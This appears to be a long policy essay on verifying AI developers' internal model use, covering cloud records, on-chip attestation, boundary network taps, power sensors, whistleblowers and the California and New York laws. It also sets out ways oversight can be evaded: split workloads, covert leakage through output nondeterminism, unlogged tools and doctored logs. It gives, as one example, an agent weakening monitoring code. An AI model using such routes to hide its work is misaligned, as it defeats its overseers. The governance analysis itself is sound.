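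Heim and colleagues think such ties create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both companies profit when the developer advances quickly. A false bill would still be risky for both, because the provider reports the payment as revenue, the developer reports it as a cost, and financial auditors examine both companies' accounts. Nobody audits power readings this way, and a provider could let them expire without breaking any rule. Where the two companies have close ties, an outsider should trust the invoice more than the telemetry.

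Some providers also compete with their customers. Google rents hardware to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models. A competitor has less reason to cover up for a customer, but the customer has more reason to encrypt everything and share as little as possible. Providers with no shares in a developer and no competing models would make better witnesses, though even they may hesitate to report a customer that provides much of their revenue.

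Heim and colleagues suggest countering these incentives with spot checks on providers, whistleblower protection, operating licences and possibly limits on the closest partnerships. Where a developer owns its data centres, they think the regulator may need to inspect them directly. They also insist that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. These suggestions are sensible, but a regulator that can inspect a developer's data centres could also inspect its logs, and would then depend much less on the provider's account.

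### Developers with several providers

OpenAI also buys computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, and Anthropic buys it from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Developers use several providers mainly to get enough capacity, so the practice isn't suspicious in itself. But each provider sees only the computing it supplies, so none can tell whether the developer's log covers the rest.

Heim and colleagues discuss this problem for training, where they worry that developers might split a run among providers to stay below a reporting threshold (the equivalent in banking is called structuring). They think a well-chosen threshold would make splitting impractical. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above what today's models use, a developer would have to divide its next run among more than ten providers. Few providers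 are large enough, and splitting the run would slow it down. They also recommend that providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a customer that trains briefly with each provider may have a modest total at each but an unusually high rate.

This reassurance doesn't apply to internal inference. Because the requests run independently, a developer could split them evenly among ten providers and lose little speed.

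Providers could remedy this by pooling their records. Egan and Heim favour sharing information but warn that US antitrust law may restrict it between competitors, and want the government to publish guidance. Pooling also requires each provider to interpret its own data correctly. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out that the defence against split training runs fails if customers can disguise training on each provider's machines.

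For internal use, collecting all the bills and adding them up would be simpler for an auditor. The auditor would need a complete list of providers, which the developer's payment records could supply. This again relies on the developer's records, but on a part that financial auditors already check. The list might still miss computing that an affiliate paid for. Some providers also rent machines from other companies, so the same hours can appear on two bills, and the auditor would have to avoid counting them twice.

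### Attempts to make record-keeping a duty

The US Commerce Department proposed customer identification rules for cloud companies in January 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text, which would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer's deal that they knew could result in training a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Each report would have given the estimated number of operations, the planned dates, the type of accelerator and how the customer protected its weights.

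California's SB 1047 was mainly about developers, but it would also have placed duties on anyone operating a very large computing cluster. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to ask about the customer's business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

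| | Commerce proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign customers | American and foreign customers above the computing threshold |
| Main records | Identity, owners, payment and contact details, internet addresses with times of access | Identity, business purpose, payment and contact details, internet addresses with times of access |
| Retention period | At least two years after the account closes or its last use | Seven years |
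| Record of inference | None | None |
| Status | Apparently never finalized | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Outsiders would have learned little about internal use at the leading American developers under either text. The Commerce proposal exempted any customer that was a US person and whose beneficial owners (the individuals who control a company or own at least a quarter of it) were all US persons. It would have covered a French developer renting from Amazon, but generally not an American one. SB 1047 included American customers, but it required operators to keep records only about their customers, so a developer running its own cluster seemingly had nobody to keep records about. The lists of internet addresses and access times, the closest thing to an access log, could show that someone at the developer had logged in to the provider's systems, but not that anyone had used a model.

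The Commerce drafters at least noticed the investment ties. In one of their examples, an American provider invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing. The provider has to report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a model of the kind in question.

Cloud companies objected to the proposal. The i2Coalition, a trade group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models when deciding what to report. That would have made reporting easier, but a report based on the customer's word adds no independent evidence. *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes warnings that developers would move to foreign providers and calls from some commenters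 to drop the disclosure requirements. Akin Gump still expected a final rule.

AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it since. The end of Biden's order removed the basis for reporting training runs, but the identity checks rest on a January 2021 executive order on foreign hacking (Department of Commerce, 2024). A later administration could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the reporting requirement. In California, SB 53, the frontier AI law that Newsom did sign in 2025, puts its duties on developers and has no equivalent of the cluster provisions.

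Heim and colleagues note that data centre operators in Europe must report a site's energy consumption and the volume of data going in and out if it has at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. The requirement has an environmental purpose, and the first reports covered all of 2023. The figures are for a whole year and a whole site, so they can show that a data centre has grown but can't separate a developer's own work from its customers'.

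The nearest American successor to the Commerce proposal is an export control. On November 19, 2026, an interim final rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap in 2023. A data centre can hardly comply without finding out where its customers are headquartered, so some know-your-customer checks will probably become routine. But these checks give a provider no reason to record how OpenAI or Anthropic uses its own models.

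## The case for evidence developers do not control

The largest cloud providers have invested in the AI developers they serve, so their records are not fully independent evidence. Some researchers therefore want evidence from instruments that neither the provider nor the developer controls. They think the value of a check is limited by how independent the instrument is, so a crude meter that belongs to the verifier may be more useful than a precise one whose readings the developer reports.

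Most compute telemetry fails this test. The counters on a chip may be accurate, but the operator's software reads and reports them, so the operator can falsify the numbers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that using counters as evidence against an uncooperative operator would require tamper-resistant ways of reading them, which do not exist yet. O'Gara and colleagues think the management software NVIDIA supplies for large clusters would be the easiest source if the operator were cooperative, but they are unsure whether a regulator could mandate it without leaving it easy to tamper with. A verifier's own power meter on the cable feeding a rack avoids this problem because its readings never pass through the developer's chips or software.

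### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, survey the possible evidence and sort it into six "layers". Fully developed, each could detect violations without the others:

- security features built into AI chips, which report what the chips ran
- network taps, which copy data passing between machines
- analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw
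- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The layers are meant to check compliance with rules on large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The developer first declares what its hardware did. The verifier then has to establish that the declared work happened and followed the rules, and that no other work ran on known hardware or in a hidden data centre. A scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a company with something to hide will cheat where it is least likely to be caught.

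### Reporting by the chip itself

Protected on-chip reporting is meant to make a chip's records trustworthy. It starts with secure boot, which lets the chip run only approved versions of its basic software. That software measures the chip's activity, ideally in a protected area that the operator can't alter. The chip then signs the measurements with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The verifier can use the matching public key to confirm that the measurements came from that chip and that nobody has changed them since.

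O'Gara and colleagues describe signed totals, such as the amount of computing or the hours a device was active. Baker and colleagues also consider certificates stating that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. These certificates would form a record of inference jobs that the developer couldn't rewrite. The chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it issued, to stop the developer from quietly withholding some.

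The same chip does the work and produces the records of it, inside the developer's building. Anyone who extracted the private key could sign false records, and similar security features have been broken before. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite the module's high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Software updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the silicon, and replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

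### Instruments outside the chip

Off-chip devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, the verifier can buy them from a supplier it trusts, and technicians can add some kinds to existing machines. But they provide less precise evidence, because the verifier has to infer from outside what a chip was doing. Baker and colleagues think narrow margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

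A network tap can capture more the closer it is to the chips, but it also becomes harder to build. Tapping the links between individual chips would require changes to proprietary hardware that carries about a terabyte a second. Links between servers are slower and more standardized, but a tap that kept everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The tap would therefore have to record a random sample or process the data as it passed. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs a controlled way to decrypt it.

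Both kinds of off-chip device probably also need a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and secures. The developer controls what information may leave it. The verifier can use the cluster to examine the declared work, or re-run parts of it, without the developer's secrets leaving.

| | Protected on-chip reporting | Network taps | Power and other analogue sensors |
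|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key | The tap, and that no data bypasses it | The sensor, and the calculation from power to computing |
| What it can show | In principle, exactly what ran | Data that passed the tap | Roughly how much ran |
| Main cost | Possibly replacing insecure chips | Installing taps, and redesigning hardware for the closest ones | Up to one sensor per chip |
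| Readiness | Basic features exist, but probably not secure enough | Components exist, but analysis is unsolved | Sensors exist, but analysis is at the laboratory stage |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long various verification options would take. A register of chips and their locations could exist within a year, and inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras without new technology. A secure processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with an existing AI chip could probably be designed and tested in under two years. Building the same security into the chips themselves might take three to five years.

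Those two years have now passed. Kimpson and colleagues still describe tamper-resistant chip readings as a future technology, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements made with laboratory equipment on a single type of chip. So Scher and Thiergart's most useful suggestion may be that access can make up for immature technology. An inspector allowed to read the code running on a cluster doesn't need a new device, although the developer may find this much harder to accept.

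Their most promising near-term mechanism would do little to restrict internal use, most of which is inference. It divides chips into groups of about 128 and severely limits the data that can pass between groups, which makes a large training run impractical but leaves text inference possible.

### A tap at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid the hardest engineering by tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world. Their design works as follows:

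1. Every cable that carries information in or out passes through a gateway device. In the usual arrangement, the gateway sits at a point where the data centre has already removed the encryption used on the outside network.
2. The gateway cleans each packet, the small unit in which networks send data. It overwrites technical fields in which either side could hide a message, using random numbers to which both sides contribute, and sends packets on to a fixed schedule.
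3. The gateway computes a hash of the content of each batch of packets.
4. Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which simply divides the light, gives the developer an identical copy. Both sides can note the time of arrival.
5. The developer stores the original content, with an index of which prompts and outputs belong to which hash.
6. Later, perhaps after months, the verifier chooses some of the hashes. The developer sends the matching originals to a separate secure facility, which recomputes the hashes and can re-run the work to see whether the model produces the same output. The verifier learns the result but doesn't see the text.

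The developer can't edit a transcript without changing its hash. If it deletes a transcript, the verifier still holds a hash that the developer can't match. The verifier also doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter, which was also the best argument for developers to log everything.

The verifier has to trust that no other cable, radio or physical channel leads out of the building, so somebody must monitor the site. The verifier must also trust its own hashing equipment. The developer relies mainly on the splitter and on its ability to recompute each hash to confirm that nothing else is reaching the verifier. Neither has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with, but this applies only to the gateway. Both would also need confidence in the facility that receives the originals, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to other research.

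Storage is affordable even on their deliberately pessimistic assumptions. A developer whose 100,000-chip cluster produced 200 million tokens a second would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million. The estimate allows 200 bytes per token, almost all of it overhead. At four bytes per token, the text alone would take up about 25 petabytes. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes, or far less if each hash covered more data.

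Longer batches are also safer for the developer. A hash normally reveals nothing about the data it covers, but if it covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would remove the problem.

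Nobody has yet validated the design in hardware, which Cankaya and colleagues say is still required. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They are optimistic because the parts already exist. Germany's stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of high-speed taps to timestamp trades precisely. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, using one inference server, one gateway and one verification server.

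### What the tap would record of internal use

In the earlier example, an engineer gives an agent an overnight task. If she sends the request from her office to a data centre elsewhere, the request crosses the boundary and leaves a hash, because the design treats the company's own network outside the data centre as external. A verifier could later demand the original request and establish what she asked for and when.

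Suppose the agent then sends 300 requests to the model and runs 40 tests, all on machines in the same data centre, so none of this crosses the boundary. In the morning the agent sends her a report, which leaves a second set of hashes. The hashes cover the beginning and end of the task, but the evidence for everything in between is still the developer's own log. They do make that log somewhat harder to fake. To re-run the work that led to the report, the facility would need the intermediate steps, and a developer that had invented them would have to make them produce exactly the same text.

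Other internal uses may leave even less evidence. When one agent starts another inside the cluster, no request from outside starts the second agent. If a model writes training material for its successor and the successor is trained in the next hall, the first thing to cross the boundary may be the finished successor. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their tap doesn't directly prevent hidden work, only the covert removal of its results. They plan to describe taps inside the cluster in later work. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unresolved problems with such internal taps, including whether the light would need amplifying after it is split and whether manufacturers could make enough suitable equipment. He recommends starting with a pilot that adds taps to a cluster used only for inference.

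Internal requests are also hard to find among customers' requests. The hashes cover the content of packets but not the network addresses, so a hash from an engineer's request looks like any other unless the content identifies the account. A random sample would probably consist mostly of customers' chats. A regulator interested in internal use might therefore require the developer to route traffic from its offices through a separate gateway.

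### Access, secrets and unverifiable traffic

Developers may object to having someone else's equipment in their data centres, since a device on every network link could spy on them or shut them down. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides can examine. The developer would also scan the devices and take a random sample apart. Disconnecting the devices from the internet would make it harder for the verifier to extract information or sabotage many devices at once. Inspectors could work under escort, as they have for decades in nuclear arms control. These precautions seem adequate for power sensors, which needn't interfere with the machines. A gateway that carries all of a data centre's traffic is a much larger risk to the business, because an ordinary breakdown could cut off that traffic and precautions against spying wouldn't prevent one.

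Secrets could also leak when the verifier analyses the evidence. A trusted cluster can limit this by releasing only a short answer, such as whether a declaration passed. But a fixed test can't be used to investigate something odd. Human auditors could investigate it, but they would have to see some intermediate results. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI agents might eventually do the auditing, because the verifier could wipe their memory afterwards. Agents are much more capable now, and their reliability and security are probably a bigger obstacle than their ability.

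Some traffic will remain unverifiable. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, so the facility has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, the worst case is 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They say that software can make inference exactly repeatable, and that DeepSeek has released tools for this which reportedly slow a model down very little. Faking hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day, or roughly one sentence of text.

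The larger figure is a serious weakness for internal use because the results of internal work can be very small. An agent's report may be a few kilobytes, which a developer could get out at far less than 40 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their gateway has to be combined with checks on how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues find that power draw alone constrains hidden computing only weakly, so a power meter, the obvious choice for those checks, would not be enough by itself.

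### When the verifier is a domestic regulator

Most of these proposals are for treaties. Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking each other, with governments willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They expect many of the mechanisms to work for domestic regulation too, but leave less capable opponents to future research. Baker and colleagues allow for a government body verifying a private company.

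A domestic regulator can trust more of the supply chain than a state monitoring a rival can. Baker and colleagues assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users might all collude under a government's direction. An American company is unlikely to persuade a chipmaker to build a secret flaw into its products, so protected on-chip reporting looks better for domestic regulation than for monitoring between rival states. But Google designs its own AI chips, so its on-chip reports would come from hardware designed by the company under examination. Off-chip instruments would be more valuable for monitoring Google.

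With the right legislation, regulators can also do things that treaty inspectors can't, such as demand documents, question employees under oath and punish false statements. An instrument then only has to make cheating too risky for executives to try, rather than impossible. The developer also has less reason to fear that the verifier will steal its models, but a regulator holding readable transcripts would attract hackers, so receiving only hashes would still be sensible.

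Verifying a treaty might mean checking whether thousands of chips spent months on undeclared work, but a domestic regulator may need much more detail. A regulator concerned with internal use might want to know whether an agent changed the company's monitoring code on a particular night, which could involve very few chips. Baker and colleagues expect small deployments to fall within the margin of error of analogue sensors, and think only on-chip reporting and network taps might detect them. A power meter could help a regulator check the total in a developer's log, but it could not identify such a small job.

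The layers that depend on people may benefit most from the move to domestic law. Intelligence agencies would have a smaller role, but a regulator could protect whistleblowers and interview staff without waiting for new hardware. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, any of whom might report a violation. They warn that automating AI development could reduce the number of people involved. A developer that uses its own models for more of its research will therefore have fewer people who see what those models do.

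## The case against relying on logs and telemetry

Independent instruments would make it harder for a developer to falsify its measurements. Sceptics have other objections, which would remain even if every meter were accurate and every log complete. Few of them oppose record-keeping itself, but together their objections make a serious case against relying on it.

### Computing without a purpose

If one engineer asks an agent to speed up the company's training code and another asks it to weaken the code that monitors agents, their inference-job records would look nearly identical, since both may use the same model for the same number of tokens on the same night. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, treat sorting workloads by power draw as only a supplement because it is too coarse to establish compliance. They add that even a perfectly verified technical rule may not address the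 danger people were originally worried about.

The amount of compute used is also a poor guide to danger. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues against laws that single out models by their training compute. She notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many weights. Hooker is writing about training, but the same problem applies to internal use. An auditor who examined the largest jobs first might spend a month on routine data generation and never reach the small job that changed the monitoring code.

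Keeping the text helps only partly. An auditor could read what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote out, but Ansari cites research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model arrived at its output. The engineer may never have typed her own reasons.

This is a good argument against treating records as conclusive proof, but a weaker one against using them as leads, since an investigator who knows which account changed a file, and when, knows whom to question. Part of Hooker's argument even supports keeping records of use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model trained below a legal threshold might match one above it if someone uses enough computing power for inference. The risk then depends on how people use the model, which a regulator can't learn from the size of the training run.

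### Records written by the party under examination

A developer that had done something wrong would have the motive and the opportunity to leave it out of its logs. Ansari's September 2026 review of twenty mechanisms for governing inference is the most systematic attempt to assess how much this matters. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits.

Ansari first rated how ready each mechanism is, using a four-step scale from a companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The other ratings are two to three years away, five to ten years away, and speculative. Ansari relied on public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the less favourable rating when in doubt. Fifteen mechanisms were rated deployable. That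 rating shows that customers can buy the technology, but not that it produces trustworthy evidence about the company selling it.

Ansari then asked whom each mechanism would work against. The possible adversaries were developers, deployers (whoever runs the model), users, and people who retrain a model after its release, each at three levels of capability. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate, three are partly effective and seventeen are inadequate. Against a deployer of medium capability, two are adequate, ten partly effective and eight inadequate. Five of the mechanisms are close to the records an auditor of internal use would want:

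| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a low-capability deployer | Against a medium-capability deployer | Against a state-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and usage accounting | Deployable | Inadequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Account identity and request tracing | Deployable | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Signed tool calls | Deployable | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| Proof from a protected chip of what it ran | Two to three years | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
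| Power monitoring per request | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

Some of these ratings are hard to make sense of. For example, token accounting has a worse rating against the weakest deployer than against a stronger one.

The reliability check doesn't settle such doubts. An engineer from outside the field independently re-rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. He agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on two, including signed tool calls. If he was right about both, thirteen mechanisms are deployable instead of fifteen. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all counted equally. Ansari acknowledges that one changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the adversary table, so the finding most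 useful to sceptics is one person's judgement.

### A company is not a state

According to Ansari, most of the failures occur because a state can run models on its own infrastructure, outside the commercial platform that does the metering and filtering. AI developers can do the same, whether they own their data centres or install their own software on rented machines.

A developer is even harder to check in one respect. Signed tool calls rate well in Ansari's table because a deployer can't forge the provider's signature. But when Anthropic runs Claude for its own engineers, Anthropic is the provider and holds the signing key. The signature might still expose tampering by an employee or agent without access to the key, but it is little evidence of what the company itself did.

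Unlike a state, a company is subject to domestic law. In a separate analysis, Ansari finds that sixteen of the twenty mechanisms would be useful to a domestic regulator, which could mandate seven of them, including token accounting and request tracing. Ansari assumes in that analysis that the company cooperates, but many companies would fall between cooperation and large-scale forgery. They might leave a tool unlogged or delete data early, yet hesitate to falsify months of records with the help of employees who might later talk. The medium-capability ratings are probably a better guide to such companies than the more pessimistic state-level ones, which may be about right for a company whose leaders have decided to lie and can find enough staff to help.

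### What collection exposes

Better records make some objections stronger. Charnock and colleagues note that compute figures could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release, and that descriptions of internal use could reveal how a company builds its models. News that one developer had shifted a lot of compute to internal research might also push others to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would address most of these risks with summaries, delayed publication and confidential reports. They concede that a regulator might still dislike what it learned, but that is a weak objection for a developer to raise.

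Staff have a stronger objection, because engineers now ask models about so much of their work that a full log of their prompts comes close to a record of their working day, including bad ideas and remarks about the boss. Ansari thinks monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether privacy law permits monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. A company could also search the log after a leak to see who had been asking about the problem, which might silence the people an investigator needs. Replacing names with codes that can be reversed only with an outsider's consent would reduce this danger. Keeping less text would reduce it further, if auditors can manage without the text.

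A large archive would also attract thieves, especially since agents' transcripts probably describe unfixed security flaws. Developers already guard model weights that are at least as valuable, and they already store customers' text. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Keeping years of internal transcripts would increase this existing risk. Deleting them early would limit what a thief could take, but it would also destroy evidence like the January transcript that Anthropic needed in August. Giving an outsider hashes of the transcripts would not prevent theft.

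Records also give power to whoever can demand them, and a regulator with a live view of every developer's research would have a great deal of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports regulating AI through computing power but warns that some versions of this approach could centralize control over an increasingly important technology. This risk is a reason to prefer requests about particular dates and systems over permanent access.

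### Burden, displacement and tidy paperwork

Dean Ball called compute thresholds a poor tool for policymakers in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, also in Hyperdimensional, he explains why thresholds matter to record-keeping rules. Checking the identity of every data centre customer would be a massive burden, so the drafters of these rules exempted customers below a threshold. If the threshold no longer separates risky customers from ordinary ones, regulators have to burden everyone or miss the cases they care about.

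Ball's point is much stronger for cloud customers in general than for internal use at a few very large developers, where storing the logs would cost little compared with inference. Reviewing the logs and deciding who may see them are larger burdens. Ball does not reject outside scrutiny, since he is a listed author of the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

The objection that logging may push work onto unlogged tools is harder to answer. Engineers who find the logged tool slow or intrusive may turn to an older model on a spare machine, or to a personal account with another company. The official log would then look complete while covering less of the work. Financial regulators have had the same problem with employees' unrecorded messages. Ansari notes that models running outside any platform have no shared monitoring, and that a determined operator can move its inference elsewhere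 instead of complying.

The most capable models are difficult to move because they need expensive accelerators and a copy of the weights, so unlogged use should leave unexplained machine-hours. A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one is much easier to run unnoticed. A logging duty would therefore work better if it covered every copy of the weights, wherever it ran, rather than only an approved tool.

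Even without displacement, a company may learn to produce good-looking records. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a regulator graded developers on the share of sessions they logged, a company could score 99 percent and still omit the sessions that mattered most. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to define their own criteria instead of validating the company's. Surprise tests would also help, such as running a harmless task through an obscure internal tool and then asking the developer to find it in the log.

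### Asking people instead

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust as models change, and would rank models by an index of several measures. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, her employer at the time, makes similar recommendations and asks for clearer rules on counting operations. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in these rules. Defenders of thresholds partly agree, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them "one tool among many". But this dispute is about which models deserve attention, and Hooker's index would not show how a developer had used a model.

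Witnesses might supply evidence that logs and telemetry lack, since insiders can explain the purpose of work and may know about work that nobody logged. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues consider these methods simple and well precedented but of uncertain reliability, because a violator can involve only a few loyal people and interviewees can lie.

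The best evidence on whistleblowers comes from Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew thirty cases from 1978 to 2020 at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker recommend legal protection, anonymous reporting and a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps 10 to 30 percent. Because their sample contains only successful and well-known cases, it can't show how often people stay silent.

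*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that existing whistleblower protections tend to apply only when an employee reports on an appropriate topic and follows the set procedure. An engineer who reported reckless but lawful internal use of a model might get no protection.

Witnesses also depend on records. In the nineteen cases where Beri and Baker could establish how long continuing wrongdoing lasted, the median was three years. An AI company that kept its logs for 30 days would have little left to confirm a witness's account of wrongdoing over such a period. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence so that they can spot false ones, but this works only if the employer has declared something. When an agent works alone all night, there may be a log but no human witness.

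Logs in turn depend on employees, who can reveal that a log is false or omits a cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore treats whistleblowers as an additional source of information and a deterrent. That seems the right role for them under domestic law too.

### The facts in dispute

Supporters of developers' logs, of cloud providers' records and of independent instruments disagree with one another as well as with the sceptics. Much of the disagreement comes down to five factual questions:

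- **Do the records exist?** The case for developers' logs assumes that companies record nearly all internal use and keep the results long enough for someone to ask. Relying on providers requires the same of their telemetry. Sceptics expect gaps in both.
- **Would anyone notice tampering?** If outsiders could detect a deleted or altered entry, it would matter much less that the developer wrote the log. Supporters of independent instruments think this requires equipment or hashes outside the developer's control.
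- **What can telemetry distinguish?** Providers' records and power meters are worth much more if an auditor can use them to tell training from inference, and declared work from undeclared work. Sceptics doubt that internal inference stands out from customers' requests.
- **How much content does an auditor need?** The objections about trade secrets, staff and theft lose much of their force if metadata is enough, and apply in full if auditors have to read prompts and outputs.
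- **Have such duties worked in other industries?** Securities firms and telephone companies have kept records under legal duties for decades. Investigators' experience with those records is the best available test of whether people evade logging or comply only on paper.

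## What the law now requires developers to record and keep

As of December 2026, no law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires an AI developer to log its ordinary internal use of its own models. All four have rules that apply to internal use, but these mostly require safety documents, in which a company describes the risks of its models and how it manages them. People write these documents every few months or when a new model comes out. Machines record usage logs, such as access logs and inference-job records, as the work happens, and a company can delete these logs every night even if it keeps every safety document for years.

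If an engineer's agent rewrites the company's training code overnight, these laws might lead to a sentence about such agents in a quarterly report, but they don't require anyone to keep the records of that work.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

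The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risk every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. Reports of critical safety incidents must state whether the incident involved internal use.

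The only retention period in SB 53 concerns redactions. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty doesn't apply to the quarterly summaries, because they are confidential and never published. The law also sets no retention period for the assessments they summarize.

The internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The office may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that permission does not cover the summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

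New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its provisions on frameworks, quarterly summaries and redactions are nearly the same as California's, including the requirement to keep unredacted information for five years.

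New York's regulator will have somewhat more power, however. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may also write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements. These powers are probably the most direct way to create a logging duty in the United States. But the act's examples of further requirements are all reports, plans and frameworks, so a developer could argue that an order to keep logs goes beyond them.

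Both states can also enforce logging commitments in a developer's own framework. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. If a framework promises that the company logs all internal use and keeps the logs for a year, the attorney general can enforce that promise, so careful lawyers will advise companies to promise little. A company can drop a promise later, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

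The two laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer without logs may honestly not know what its agents did. If it made a confident statement that turned out to be false, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to make that statement without supporting records.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

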